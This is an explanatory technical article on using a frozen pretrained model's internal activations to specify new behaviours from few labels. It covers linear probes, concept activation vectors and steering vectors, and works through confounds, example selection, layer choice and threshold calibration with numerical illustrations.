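# Specifying new behaviour from few labels with a pretrained model's internal features

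## What it means to specify a behaviour with features a model already has

A neural network trained for one task usually represents many things that nobody labelled for it. People can sometimes specify a new behaviour by giving a few examples that pick out one of these things and building the behaviour on it, instead of training a network to recognise that thing from scratch.

A robot's owner wants it to pick up cups by the handle. The owner has a network trained on photographs of whole objects, with labels such as "cup" and "dog" but none for the parts of objects, and draws a box around the handle in three photographs. Three boxes are far too few to train an image network of ordinary size, but they may be enough to identify which of the network's existing internal signals go with handles. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) give this example in *Growing Interpretable Part Graphs on ConvNets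 via Multi-Shot Learning*, reasoning that a person teaching a robot on the spot has no time to label more. They tested their method on animals rather than cups. With three labelled boxes per body part, it placed the centre of the head correctly in 73.0% of cases, averaged over six kinds of animal. A robot that finds the handle may still fail to grasp it. Mug handles are thin, curved and different from mug to mug, and according to *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026), a small error in the estimated pose can make the gripper miss the handle or hit the mug.

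### Activations, layers and directions

A neural network processes its input in stages called layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous layer, using weights set during training, and passes on a new list of numbers. The list that one layer computes for one input is called an activation. The language models in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) include GPT-2-XL, whose activations have 1,600 numbers at each position in the text.

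A feature is something about the input that the network represents in these numbers, for example that the picture contains a handle or that a film review is favourable. Sometimes one number tracks the feature, but often the feature is spread over several. In image networks the natural unit is the filter, which responds to one local pattern wherever it appears in the picture. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) describes work by Fong and colleagues in which a weighted combination of filters represented a concept better than a single filter did. A set of weights over the list of numbers is a direction in the space of all possible activations, which is why people often speak of "features as directions".

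The dot product measures how far an activation extends along such a direction. It is the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries. If activations had only three entries, the handle direction might be v = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1. A photograph of a mug with activation (2, 1, 0) would then have a dot product with v of 1.2 + 0.8 + 0 = 2.0. A photograph of a drinking glass with activation (1, −0.5, 3) would have a dot product of 0.6 − 0.4 + 0 = 0.2. The glass's large third entry makes no difference because the third axis is at right angles to v. The user still has to choose a cut-off, say 1, above which the dot product counts as "handle".

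The same direction can also be used to change an activation. Adding 2v to the activation for the glass gives (2.2, 1.1, 3), which raises the handle reading from 0.2 to 2.2. The later layers then receive an activation that reads as a glass with a handle. Their output changes accordingly only if they use that direction, and the reading alone is not enough to tell whether they do.

### Why training leaves features that nobody asked for

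A network that has to tell kitchens from bathrooms will do better if some part of it responds to ovens and bathtubs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) found roughly this in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, where networks trained only to name the scene had developed detectors for objects. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) examines a network trained on 365 scene categories. It compares the 512 units of the last convolutional layer with 1,825 concepts outlined in test images, and finds units that match 51 object classes, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Detectors for parts were most varied two layers earlier, so the best layer for finding part of an object may not be the best for finding the whole object.

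The training task influences which features appear. The network in *Learning Sight from Sound* (2017) was trained to predict the background sound that goes with a video image. It developed more detectors for things with a characteristic sound, such as babies and waterfalls, than a network trained on scene labels did. By the same reasoning, if handles help to separate cups from glasses, a network trained on whole objects should be more likely to develop a feature for handles than one for cracked handles.

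A later layer can hold no more information about the input than an earlier one, as Alain and Bengio (2016) stressed in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as raw code. The code holds at least as much information, but only the photograph is useful to a person standing near the lion. Training puts the information into a form that a simple readout can use. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, a linear readout of the object class was wrong 99% of the time on the raw pixels and 31% of the time at the last of the 16 blocks they measured. The training objective pushes only the final layer to separate the classes linearly, and the separation in earlier layers is a by-product.

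Those were classes the network had been trained on. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, tested new ones, such as coatis and numbats. They averaged the activations for a few examples of each animal and assigned each new picture to the animal with the nearer average. Accuracy was very high with a pretrained network but poor with a randomly weighted network or raw pixels, so in this case the saving in labels came from the training. The random network is a useful control because untrained layers can also improve accuracy. On handwritten digits, an easier task with plentiful labels, Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers cut the error of a linear readout from 8% to 2%.

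In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) concluded more generally that pointing to a concept is harder than learning it. A simulation of every molecule in a forest would contain all the information about its trees but provide no simple way to pick out the concept "tree". Trained networks often do provide one, as a single unit or direction.

### Directions as a working assumption

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. Some language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year on a circle, and the numbers in an addition problem on a spiral. For other relations, the form depends on the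 training text. Researchers found a linear relation between countries and their capitals, which often appear together, but none between companies and their chief executives. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version almost certainly false for current language model designs, but accepts that directions approximate many features well over a useful range.

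The weak version has the opposite problem. No failure can refute it, because any feature that fails can be excluded from the "some". Lee, Canby and colleagues therefore propose tying each claim to one model, one layer, one feature and one set of inputs. The feature counts as linearly represented there if some weighted sum of the activation's values, plus a constant, predicts the true labels with an average error below a stated tolerance. This is also the version that matters to the robot's owner, who needs a direction for handles at a particular layer of this network, for photographs like those the robot will take.

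Whether a readout finds a feature also depends on how the person describes it. In an experiment by Nanda and colleagues, described in the survey, a network was trained on records of games of Othello. Linear readouts trained to tell black pieces from white ones were right only 62–75% of the time, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. Readouts trained on "my piece" versus "your piece" were right 99% of the time at the fourth layer. The network represented the board relative to the player whose turn it was, so anyone labelling by colour would have concluded that it held very little of this information.

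A layer can store many more features than it has neurons. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes storing features as directions from making them linearly readable, and proves that a layer can do both for a number of features that grows exponentially with its number of neurons.

### Recognising, locating and changing

"Specifying a behaviour" covers three different jobs. A specification may have to recognise something, such as a handle in a photograph or a false claim in a chatbot's answer. It may have to locate something, such as the handle a gripper is meant to grasp, and even a perfect yes-or-no answer doesn't give the handle's position. Or it may have to change what the model does, for example by making a language model write favourable reviews.

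Success at one job does not guarantee success at the others. Lee, Canby and colleagues distinguish between a feature being readable from a model's activations and the model using that feature to produce its output, and note that many authors conflate the two. Lee, Lanza and Wermter similarly warn that a readout can detect something that only correlates with the concept and that the model ignores. A direction that detects handles very well might have no effect when added to the activation.

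Four methods do most of this work:

- A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to labelled examples, that predicts whether a concept is present.
- A concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction that separates the activations of concept examples from those of other examples, and its use is to test whether a decision such as "zebra" depends on a concept such as stripes.
- A filter-based part model selects filters that respond at a steady position relative to a labelled part, and uses them to find that part in new images.
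- A steering vector is a list of numbers that the user adds to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its output.

All of these methods work on a frozen model, meaning a pretrained model whose weights don't change. Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged, and it needs no labels or access to the activations, so where it works there is little reason to use anything else. However, it requires a model that takes instructions, which a plain image classifier does not, and Turner and colleagues cite research that found its reliability limited.

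Fine-tuning instead adjusts all the weights to fit new examples. It can give a model a feature that it lacked, but it needs more labels and may damage the model's other abilities. Zhang and colleagues froze their network so that they could keep adding parts without disturbing earlier ones, although they had first tuned it to each kind of animal using whole-object labels. They compared it with Fast-RCNN, a detector that they tuned on the same images and then trained on the same part boxes. With three boxes, the detector found the centre of the head in 32.7% of cases, against 73.0% for the frozen network. With twelve boxes the figures were 54.5% and 75.1%, so the frozen network gained little from the extra labels while the detector was still improving.

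### Where the methods came from

In 2016, Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes as measuring instruments, likening them to thermometers placed at many points in a network without influencing it. Zhang and colleagues' part graphs date from the same year. In 2017, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues presented concept activation vectors in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. Users could define a concept with their own examples, even if it was not among the labels the network was trained on. Some experiments used only 30 pictures from a search engine as examples.

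Steering vectors in their present form date from 2023, but by 2016 researchers working on image generation were already shifting activations along a direction that corresponded to smiling. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) brought the term to language models, using a separate numerical search for each sentence. Turner and colleagues replaced the search by subtracting the activation for "Hate" from the activation for "Love". *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) averaged such differences over hundreds of pairs to reduce noise. This method is still used, for example in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026).

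Interest has grown quickly since then, from 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 to 447 in 2025, by Lee, Canby and colleagues' count. In a newer use, for training, *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) turned probe readings into a reward, the number that reinforcement learning trains a model to increase.

### What reuse gains and what it risks

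A few labels always fit more than one concept. Three boxes around handles may fit "thin curved thing" or "whatever sticks out on the right" as well as they fit "handle". A large network trained from scratch could learn any of these, or a rule about pixels that no person would think of. A probe on a frozen model can learn far fewer rules, because it can only combine features the model already has. Prasad and colleagues give this as a reason for using small probes, noting that a highly flexible reward model can fit limited data in many ways, some of which fail on new cases.

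Narrowing the candidate concepts helps only if the intended one remains. If the network has no usable feature for handles but a good one for "cup seen from the side", three photographs taken from the side will select that feature, and the result will look correct until someone turns a cup around. The same worry arises with language. In *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI*, Byrnes asks how anyone would know that a set of activations stands for human flourishing and not for a person saying the words "human flourishing".

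Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, worked out how the number of labels a model needs depends on how well its representation matches the person's. In their example, a modern chemist demonstrates a reaction to a sixteenth-century alchemist, who learns little from it because he divides up the world differently. In their model, the teacher answers questions of the form "is a closer to b than to c?", and ε is the probability that the learner's own representation would give the opposite answer. The minimum number of answers needed to place a new object is proportional to 1 / (1 − H(ε)), where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε). This factor is 1 with perfect agreement, about 1.9 at 10% disagreement and about 8.4 at 30%. At 50%, no number of answers is enough. Above 50% the factor falls again, because a learner that is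 reliably wrong can reverse every answer.

The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped curve, and a comparison of 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements showed one. Models that matched people either closely or badly learned new classes from few examples better than models in between. A close match therefore helps but isn't required. The match is also an average over many images, so a model with a good average can still lack the feature somebody needs.

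More recent work retrains models to bring their features closer to human judgements. Lampinen and Greff (2025), in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, report that when people choose the odd one out among a fox, a starfish and a cat, most pick the starfish. Most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on background colour and texture. Retraining the models on millions of human-like judgements of this kind made them better at learning a category from a single picture. The underlying study, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), tested this on eight tasks by fitting linear probes to one or ten examples per class before and after retraining. A person with three labelled handles seldom has the means to retrain a model and has to rely on the choice of examples instead.

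## Choosing the labelled examples

When there are few labels and the activation vectors have many dimensions, a fitted probe will nearly always classify the labelled examples correctly, whatever the labels are. Its accuracy on those examples is therefore very weak evidence that it has learned the intended concept. How it classifies new cases depends on which examples the person chose and on how the fitting method selects among the many probes that fit them.

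### Why a perfect fit proves little

Suppose someone marks 20 sentences as expressing ambition or not, and fits a linear probe to the activations of Llama-3-8B, a language model with 4,096 numbers per activation. Each sentence is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, and the probe has to find a plane with the "yes" points on one side and the "no" points on the other. With two possible labels per sentence there are 2^20 = 1,048,576 possible labellings. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how many of them a plane through the origin can separate. For N points in d dimensions the number is

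C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)].

The formula holds for points in general position, meaning that any d or fewer of them are linearly independent. The 20 sentences meet this condition if no activation is a weighted sum of the others. Such a sum would be rare, because it would have to match all 4,096 numbers in the activation. A plane can separate only 382 of the labellings in 3 dimensions, exactly half in 10 dimensions, and all of them in 20 or more.

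Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that adds the points one at a time. If some plane that separates the earlier points also passes through the new one, tilting it slightly puts the new point on either side, so the old labelling extends to two new ones. Otherwise it extends to only one. Requiring the plane to pass through a given point removes one dimension, so C(N+1, d) = C(N, d) + C(N, d−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

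The 20 labels also don't determine the label of a 21st sentence. A plane can separate 21 points under any of their 2^21 possible labellings, so some planes that fit the existing labels put the new sentence on the "yes" side and others put it on the "no" side. Cover calls such a point ambiguous. Even with 8,192 labelled sentences, twice the number of dimensions in Llama-3-8B, random labels have a 50% chance of being separable.

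The same happens with real images. *Probing the Probes* (Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke, 2025) fitted probes for 148 kinds of object to the activations of an image network, using 50 pictures with the object and 50 without. Every probe separated its training pictures perfectly, but the average accuracy on new pictures was 81%.

That is well above the 50% expected from guessing, so something other than the labels must favour some planes over others. Two possible causes that Cover's count leaves out are the clustering of examples within a category and the bias of the training method. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues point out that when the examples are separable, plain logistic regression has no single best solution, and the result depends on the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, makes small repeated corrections and tends towards the plane with the widest gap between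 the two groups, while Adam, a popular variant, produces noticeably different weights.

### How a confound gets into the direction

A made-up case with two features shows how the choice of examples and the fitting method interact. The first feature is 1 if an object is striped, and the second is 1 if the photograph shows it outdoors. The user means "striped", but labels two striped objects outdoors, both (1, 1), as positives and two plain objects indoors, both (0, 0), as negatives. A simple fitting method subtracts the average of the negatives from the average of the positives, which gives the direction (1, 1). A striped object indoors and a plain object outdoors then both score 1, exactly on the threshold halfway between the two averages, because the labels don't distinguish stripes from being outdoors.

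Now the user adds two conflict examples: a striped object indoors, (1, 0), as a positive and a plain object outdoors, (0, 1), as a negative. The positive average becomes (1, 2/3) and the negative average becomes (0, 1/3), so the direction is (1, 1/3) and the midpoint threshold is 2/3. The striped object indoors scores 1 and the plain one outdoors scores 1/3, so the probe classifies both correctly. A third of the confound remains in the direction because two thirds of the positives but only one third of the negatives are outdoors, and it disappears only when those shares are equal.

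The strength of each feature matters as well. If this network represents "outdoors" with a 3 and "striped" with a 1, the same six photographs give the direction (1, 1) and a threshold of 2. The striped object indoors scores 1 and the plain object outdoors scores 3, so the probe gets both wrong, even though both were in its training set. Equal shares of outdoor photographs in the two classes would still remove the confound completely. So would choosing the direction with the widest gap between the classes, which for these six points is (1, 0) at either strength. However, the widest gap depends only on the examples nearest the boundary, and one wrong label among them can change its direction.

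Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues measured how much of this happens with ordinary photographs. They fitted a probe for a concept such as horses, collected 50 pictures that it had wrongly marked as containing horses, and fitted a second probe with those pictures as its positive examples. The second probes were trained without any example of their concept, yet they recognised it with an average accuracy of 74%, against 81% for the ordinary probes. The average cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was 0.62, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means directions at right angles. Between the related concepts "sink" and "toilet" it was 0.44. Some of the overlap follows from the procedure, because the first probe selected the second one's pictures, and some of those may show animals that look like horses. Even so, a good score on new pictures is weak evidence that a probe detects the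 horse rather than the field around it.

### Contrast pairs and the choice of negatives

A contrast pair keeps the confound the same in both examples. If the user photographs a striped shirt on a washing line and then a plain shirt on the same line, the activations are (1, 1) and (0, 1), and subtracting the second from the first leaves (1, 0). One pair is enough in this example, however strongly the network represents the outdoors. The subtraction also removes confounds that nobody thought of, if they are the same in both pictures, but it can't remove anything that changes along with the concept. For example, a mug without its handle is also narrower and more symmetrical, and if the second picture shows a drinking glass instead, the material changes too.

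Where pairs are hard to get, the user needs a separate set of negatives. Kim and colleagues proposed using either random examples or examples of a contrary concept as the negatives for concept activation vectors. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, use random examples because they are easier to obtain, and adding more of them makes the resulting vector vary less.

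The two kinds of negatives can lead to different concepts. With random negatives, the direction picks up everything that distinguishes the positives from an average picture. If the pictures of stripes are mostly close-ups of cloth, the direction will include "close-up" and "cloth". Using close-ups of dotted and zigzag cloth as negatives would remove both from the direction, along with the general idea of a pattern. But a probe trained only to tell stripes from dots may respond unpredictably to a blank wall, so a mixture of negatives is often safer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) found in *Explaining Explainability* that the choice of negatives could substantially change what a vector meant, including in a classifier for melanoma.

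A vector for one concept is called entangled with a second concept if every example of the second scores higher on it than every example without the second. For example, a vector labelled "striped" might also stand for "red". If all the positive examples have their stripes on the same side of the picture, the vector could also come to mean stripes on that side. This is a reason for the robot's owner to draw boxes around one handle that points left, one that points right and one that points towards the camera.

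Negatives are usually easy to collect, and using many more of them than positives can help when positives are scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam in company email and dishonest answers by a language model. They measured the AUC, the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative. With 1 to 10 positives, using all the available negatives (1,750 emails or 340 answers) instead of only as many as there were positives raised the AUC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain was almost zero. The benefit carried over poorly to spam in text messages, where the AUC rose by only 0.012 with few positives and fell slightly with many. From the extra negatives, a probe apparently learns what is ordinary in that company's email, which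 is less useful elsewhere.

### The collection the examples come from

Two correctly labelled sets of examples of the same concept can give almost unrelated directions in the same network. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) used one scene-recognition network and two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, and fitted a vector on each collection for each of 32 concepts. The vectors worked well on their own collections, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the average cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept was only about 0.08. The similarity was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly negative for "rock".

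They suspect that the difference comes from what the collections contain. Dogs, for instance, appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures and 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures. A low similarity doesn't prove that two vectors would disagree about a particular picture, since the vectors may differ mainly along directions in which pictures hardly vary. But the same problem appeared when they labelled each of the network's units with the concept it responded to most. Of 123 units, 60 got very different labels from the two collections, including one labelled "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

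To explain a network, Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend examples that resemble its training pictures. Someone who wants to specify a behaviour also needs examples that resemble the situations where it will run. For the household robot, that means cups on the kitchen table, photographed by its own camera, with the usual clutter around them. Catalogue photographs on a white background are easier to find but leave most of this out.

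### Writing the definition without giving the label away

When the examples are text, people often write new ones or have a model write them, which makes it easy to balance positives and negatives. It also creates new confounds. If the positives are longer than the negatives, cover different topics or use telltale words, a probe can predict the label from those differences without detecting the concept.

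In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) set out a procedure to guard against such leaks and tried it on four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. They began with a draft definition of each concept. A language model that had not seen the draft wrote examples with and without the concept, and each researcher then labelled these independently, using both the draft and their own intuition. This exposed features they were relying on but had not written down. They added those, removed features that turned out not to matter, and had a final definition after two or three rounds. Ambition, for example, became a character's desire to reach a goal, status or result through their own effort, skill or courage, which rules out someone who merely hopes to win the lottery.

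To control the wording, the researchers collected 30,000 short passages from old books, chosen without any of the concepts in mind. For each passage it received, GPT-4o wrote two new ones modelled on it, one with the concept and one without. In one pair, Jake announces that he aims to reach a million followers this year, and Sarah posts that she needs her followers to see something. The researchers changed the setting every five examples, using settings such as the workplace, sport and politics, and threw out pairs that contained the concept's name or a close synonym. They then used a second prompt to have the model relabel every passage according to the concept's definition, and kept only pairs with opposite labels. The new labels agreed with human labels in 92–98% of cases. For ambition and envy, however, the researchers had first removed the examples on which their four annotators were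 unsure or divided, so the figures for those two concepts are weak evidence about borderline cases.

Probes on Llama-3-8B then recognised ambition with up to 92% accuracy. But a probe given only the average of the model's input embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent each word or part of a word before the model processes any context, reached 87%. Vocabulary alone was therefore enough for most of the result. That is partly legitimate, because people do express ambition with words like "reach" and "achieve", but it also looks like leakage in places. In another of the published pairs, the ambitious passage is about a startup founder and the other is about an elderly gentleman at a museum, so topic and age differ as well as ambition. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that they did not check systematically whether the pairs kept to their patterns, and that one model wrote both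 the training and the test examples, which may inflate the probes' accuracy.

They also tested the probes on 50 stories of 32 sentences, with ambition appearing in only two sentences of each. A probe reading the activation at the latest word rose above its threshold in those sentences and fell again afterwards, while one reading the average of all activations so far did not. The first probe therefore follows what is happening at that point in the story, though it may still be reacting to the words used there. A simple precaution when building such a set is to fit one classifier on the length of each example and another on its word counts. If either does nearly as well as the probe, the examples need more work.

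Leakage is worst when a model writes examples for only one class. Tyagi and Heimersheim had GPT-4o mini write extra spam messages based on 1 to 10 real ones, and left the negatives unchanged. Doubling the positives with generated messages helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. With 10 or 20 times as many positives, the probes got worse, probably because they were detecting the model's style. Some of the generated messages were also nearly identical. Having the same model rewrite the negatives would at least put its style in both classes.

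### Choosing the next example to label

A probe fitted to the first few labels can help choose which examples to label next. In active learning, the computer chooses unlabelled examples and a person labels them. A common rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples for which the current model's predictions are least certain. In the striped case with four labels, it picks the two conflict examples the user needs, the striped object indoors and the plain object outdoors, because both lie exactly on the threshold.

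Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task*, tested uncertainty sampling on photographs of land birds and water birds, 95% of which had the matching background. It picked far more of the mismatched pictures than random choice did, although nobody had told the network that backgrounds mattered. It needed a fifth as many labels to reach the accuracy that random choice ended with. On three other tasks, random choice needed only 1.3 to 1.8 times as many labels as uncertainty sampling. Networks without pretraining gained nothing from uncertainty sampling or did worse with it. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps because it makes bird and background easy to separate linearly, and they confirmed that pretrained activations had this property. They retrained the whole network after each batch, though, so the reduction in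 labels may differ for a probe on a frozen model.

Uncertainty is a poor guide at the start, when the model has too few labels to estimate it well. *When, Where, How* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Hacohen and colleagues in which typical examples were most useful while labels were scarce, and uncertain ones became more useful later. The 2026 paper extends the question to frozen models for tabular data.

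The pretrained model's features can help in choosing a varied first batch to label. Mirzaee, Fallah Estalkhzir and Mohammadi (2026), in *Enhancing Active Learning Performance with Initial Data Selection Based on Foundation Models*, grouped image regions by their features and chose 50 pictures that covered the groups evenly. On aerial photographs, a detector trained on these pictures scored 43.8 on a standard 100-point accuracy measure, against 37.2 for one trained on 50 random pictures. After four more rounds of labelling, the scores were 56.9 and 56.4, so the choice mattered mainly when there were few labels.

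Cruder uses of activations have failed. In *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026) tested whether simple statistics, such as the average or largest activation, could predict which example would help a language model most in its prompt. No correlation was stronger than 0.33, and on one task they examined closely, the statistics never identified the best example.

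Uncertainty sampling also works less well when the confound is strong. If the network represents "outdoors" three times as strongly as "striped", the four original labels give the direction (1, 3) and a threshold of 5. The training examples score 0 and 10, and the two conflict examples score 1 and 9. The probe misclassifies both conflict examples, and their scores are almost as far from the threshold as those of the training examples, so in a large collection many less useful pictures may be queued ahead of them. A user who can guess the confound does better to look for conflict examples directly, and automatic methods can also search for rival concepts.

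If the collection contains no conflict examples, somebody has to make them. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a program alters a picture so that the classifier classifies it differently, then shows a person both versions side by side. The person only decides whether to add the altered picture to the training data or discard it. The experiments include a control that makes this choice at random, to test whether the person's decisions matter or just the extra pictures.

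## Recognising the behaviour: linear probes

A linear probe gives an activation x the score w · x + b, where the weights w form a direction and b shifts the zero point. Fitting w and b to labelled examples is quick. The result depends more on other choices: which layer to use, how to turn a text's many activations into one score, how to reduce the influence of confounds, and where to set the cut-off.

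### Choosing a layer

A language model computes one activation per layer for every token, which is a word or part of a word. Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so a message of 100 tokens gives 8,000 activations, each with 8,192 numbers. Users usually choose which layer to probe by cross-validation. They split the labelled examples into, say, five parts. For each layer, they fit a probe on four parts and test it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been used for testing. They then choose the layer with the best average score.

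McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared layers for probes that detect high-stakes conversations, in which a mistake by the model could do substantial harm. Accuracy rose up to layer 30 of 80 and then fell slowly. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that a layer about halfway through Llama-3.1-8B worked best, though only by a slim margin. Someone with too few labels to compare layers can therefore reasonably start with a middle layer.

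Probes can also use nearly all the layers. Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, fitted one probe per layer and then a second-stage probe that weighted the layers' scores. The second stage has to be fitted to scores on examples held out from the first stage, because almost any probe looks perfect on its own training examples.

Comparing more probes makes it more likely that one will score well by luck. In *Activations as Features*, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025) predicted essay marks from the output of each attention head, a component of a layer. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 of these heads. They reported the result for the head that did best on the test essays, and warn that this rules out a fair comparison with other scoring systems. If 1,024 probes guessed the labels of 20 test examples at random, there would be a 73% chance that at least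 one got 17 or more right. The final test therefore needs examples that weren't used to choose the layer or head.

Sometimes no layer gives a reliable probe. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) used a driving simulator to make street scenes that differed in only one respect, and fitted probes throughout six small models that take images and text. Probes could detect an object's presence from the middle of the image-processing part through to the final layer. No layer in any of the six models had a separate direction for whether the object faced left or right, although the spatial layout of the early activations sometimes revealed this at short range. Even presence became harder to detect as the object moved further away. The robot's owner should expect a probe for "there is a handle" to work better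 than one for "the handle points left".

### From many activations to one score

A label usually applies to a whole message, so the user has to combine the tokens' activations. Write s₁ to s_T for the scores w · x of a text's T tokens. The common rules are:

| Rule | Score for the whole text | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | s_T | Prompts that end with a question about the concept |
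| Mean | (s₁ + … + s_T) / T | Concepts that depend on the whole text; few labels |
| Maximum | The largest s_t | Brief mentions in short texts |
| Maximum of rolling means | The largest average over any run of, say, 10 tokens | A short passage in a long text |
| Attention | Σ a_t (v · x_t), with a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ exp(q · x_j) | Enough labels to fit q as well as v |

In the attention rule, q determines how much each token counts and v determines what it contributes. McKenzie and colleagues found that attention worked best on their development data, closely followed by the mean and a rule that weights each token by its own score. The last token consistently performed badly. With small training sets, the mean worked best, since it has no weights to fit beyond w and b.

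Hazenoot and colleagues found instead that the last token was best for recognising environmental content in sentences from company reports. They had placed each sentence in a prompt that described the topic and asked about it, which probably explains the difference, because the last token was then the point at which the model would begin its answer. The accuracy of last-token probes for governance content varied by 3 to 5 percentage points across seven versions of the prompt, and versions that defined the concept generally did better than the bare sentence.

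For the other two topics, social matters and governance, they did best with a different kind of maximum, taken separately for each entry of the activation before fitting the probe. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this worked poorly, and argue that single entries are unlikely to be meaningful on their own. This method can be tested by cross-validation, but it is probably not a good default.

Many users also standardise the activations, subtracting each entry's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Both numbers should come only from the training part of each split, or information about the test examples leaks into the probe. In the earlier example where the network represents "outdoors" three times as strongly as "striped", standardising removes the difference in strength, but in a real network, where features are spread over many entries, it removes only part of the difference.

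### Fitting the direction

Let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations of the positive and negative examples. The simplest probe is the difference of means:

w = μ₊ − μ₋, with b = −w · (μ₊ + μ₋) / 2.

The covariance-corrected form, also known as linear discriminant analysis, gives less weight to directions in which examples with the same label differ a lot:

w = (Σ + εI)⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋).

Here Σ is the pooled within-class covariance, which measures how the entries vary, separately and together, around each class's average. I is the identity matrix, and the small constant ε keeps the inverse finite where the examples don't vary.

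L2-penalised logistic regression chooses the w and b that minimise

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where yᵢ is 1 for positives and −1 for negatives. The first term is large when examples fall on the wrong side of the boundary or close to it, and the second keeps the weights small.

For the six photographs of striped and plain objects, the difference of means was (1, 1/3), so the confound, "outdoors", had a third of the weight of the concept, "striped". Within each class, "striped" has a variance of 0 and "outdoors" has a variance of 2/9. With ε = 0.1, the correction divides the first entry by 0.1 and the second by 0.322, which gives about (10, 1.03). This reduces the confound's weight from a third of the concept's to about a tenth.

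The correction also helps when the network represents "outdoors" with a 3, where the difference of means misclassified both conflict examples. The corrected direction is about (10, 0.48) with a threshold of 5.7. It correctly classifies both examples, since the striped object indoors scores 10 and the plain object outdoors scores 1.4. But the correction depends on having the two conflict examples. In the original four photographs neither feature varies within a class, so the correction divides both by 0.1 and leaves the direction at (1, 1).

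Logistic regression lies between two methods already described. With a very heavy penalty and equal class sizes, its direction approaches the difference of means. As the penalty shrinks, it approaches the direction with the widest gap between the classes. For the six photographs, the confound's share falls from 0.25 at λ = 1 to 0.13 at λ = 0.1 and 0.08 at λ = 0.01. A light penalty looks better here, but a heavier one is safer when some labels may be wrong.

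With fewer than about 20 labels, the difference of means is usually the best start. It needs only two averages and has nothing to tune. For activations with 4,096 entries, Σ contains about 8.4 million distinct numbers, but 20 examples show variation within the classes in at most 18 directions. A tiny ε would then put nearly all the weight on directions in which these 20 examples happen not to vary. Logistic regression avoids estimating Σ, but it requires choosing λ, and a handful of labels is too few to determine the best value.

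Unlabelled activations help with part of this problem. The covariance of all activations, regardless of label, differs from Σ only by a term along μ₊ − μ₋, which changes the length of w but not its direction. The user can therefore estimate the covariance from thousands of unlabelled inputs, provided they come from the same kind of source as the labelled ones, and use the labels only for the two averages. For the same reason, ridge regression, which Chi and colleagues used to predict essay marks, gives the covariance-corrected direction when the labels are yes or no and the data are centred.

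With hundreds of labels, penalised logistic regression is the natural choice. It was most often the best of the five methods Kantamneni and colleagues compared on raw activations. More flexible probes do not necessarily help. Chi and colleagues compared small neural networks with linear probes on three language models, and the linear probes did better on all three.

### Setting the threshold and calibrating

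Logistic regression converts a score s into a probability, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), but these probabilities are often wrong. Without a penalty, a probe that separates its training examples can always lower its loss by making its weights larger, which pushes every probability towards 0 or 1. A standard remedy, Platt scaling, replaces s with a·s + c and fits a and c on labelled examples that the probe was not trained on. This does not change the ranking of the inputs, so the AUC stays the same. A high AUC is therefore no evidence that the probabilities are right or that the threshold is well chosen.

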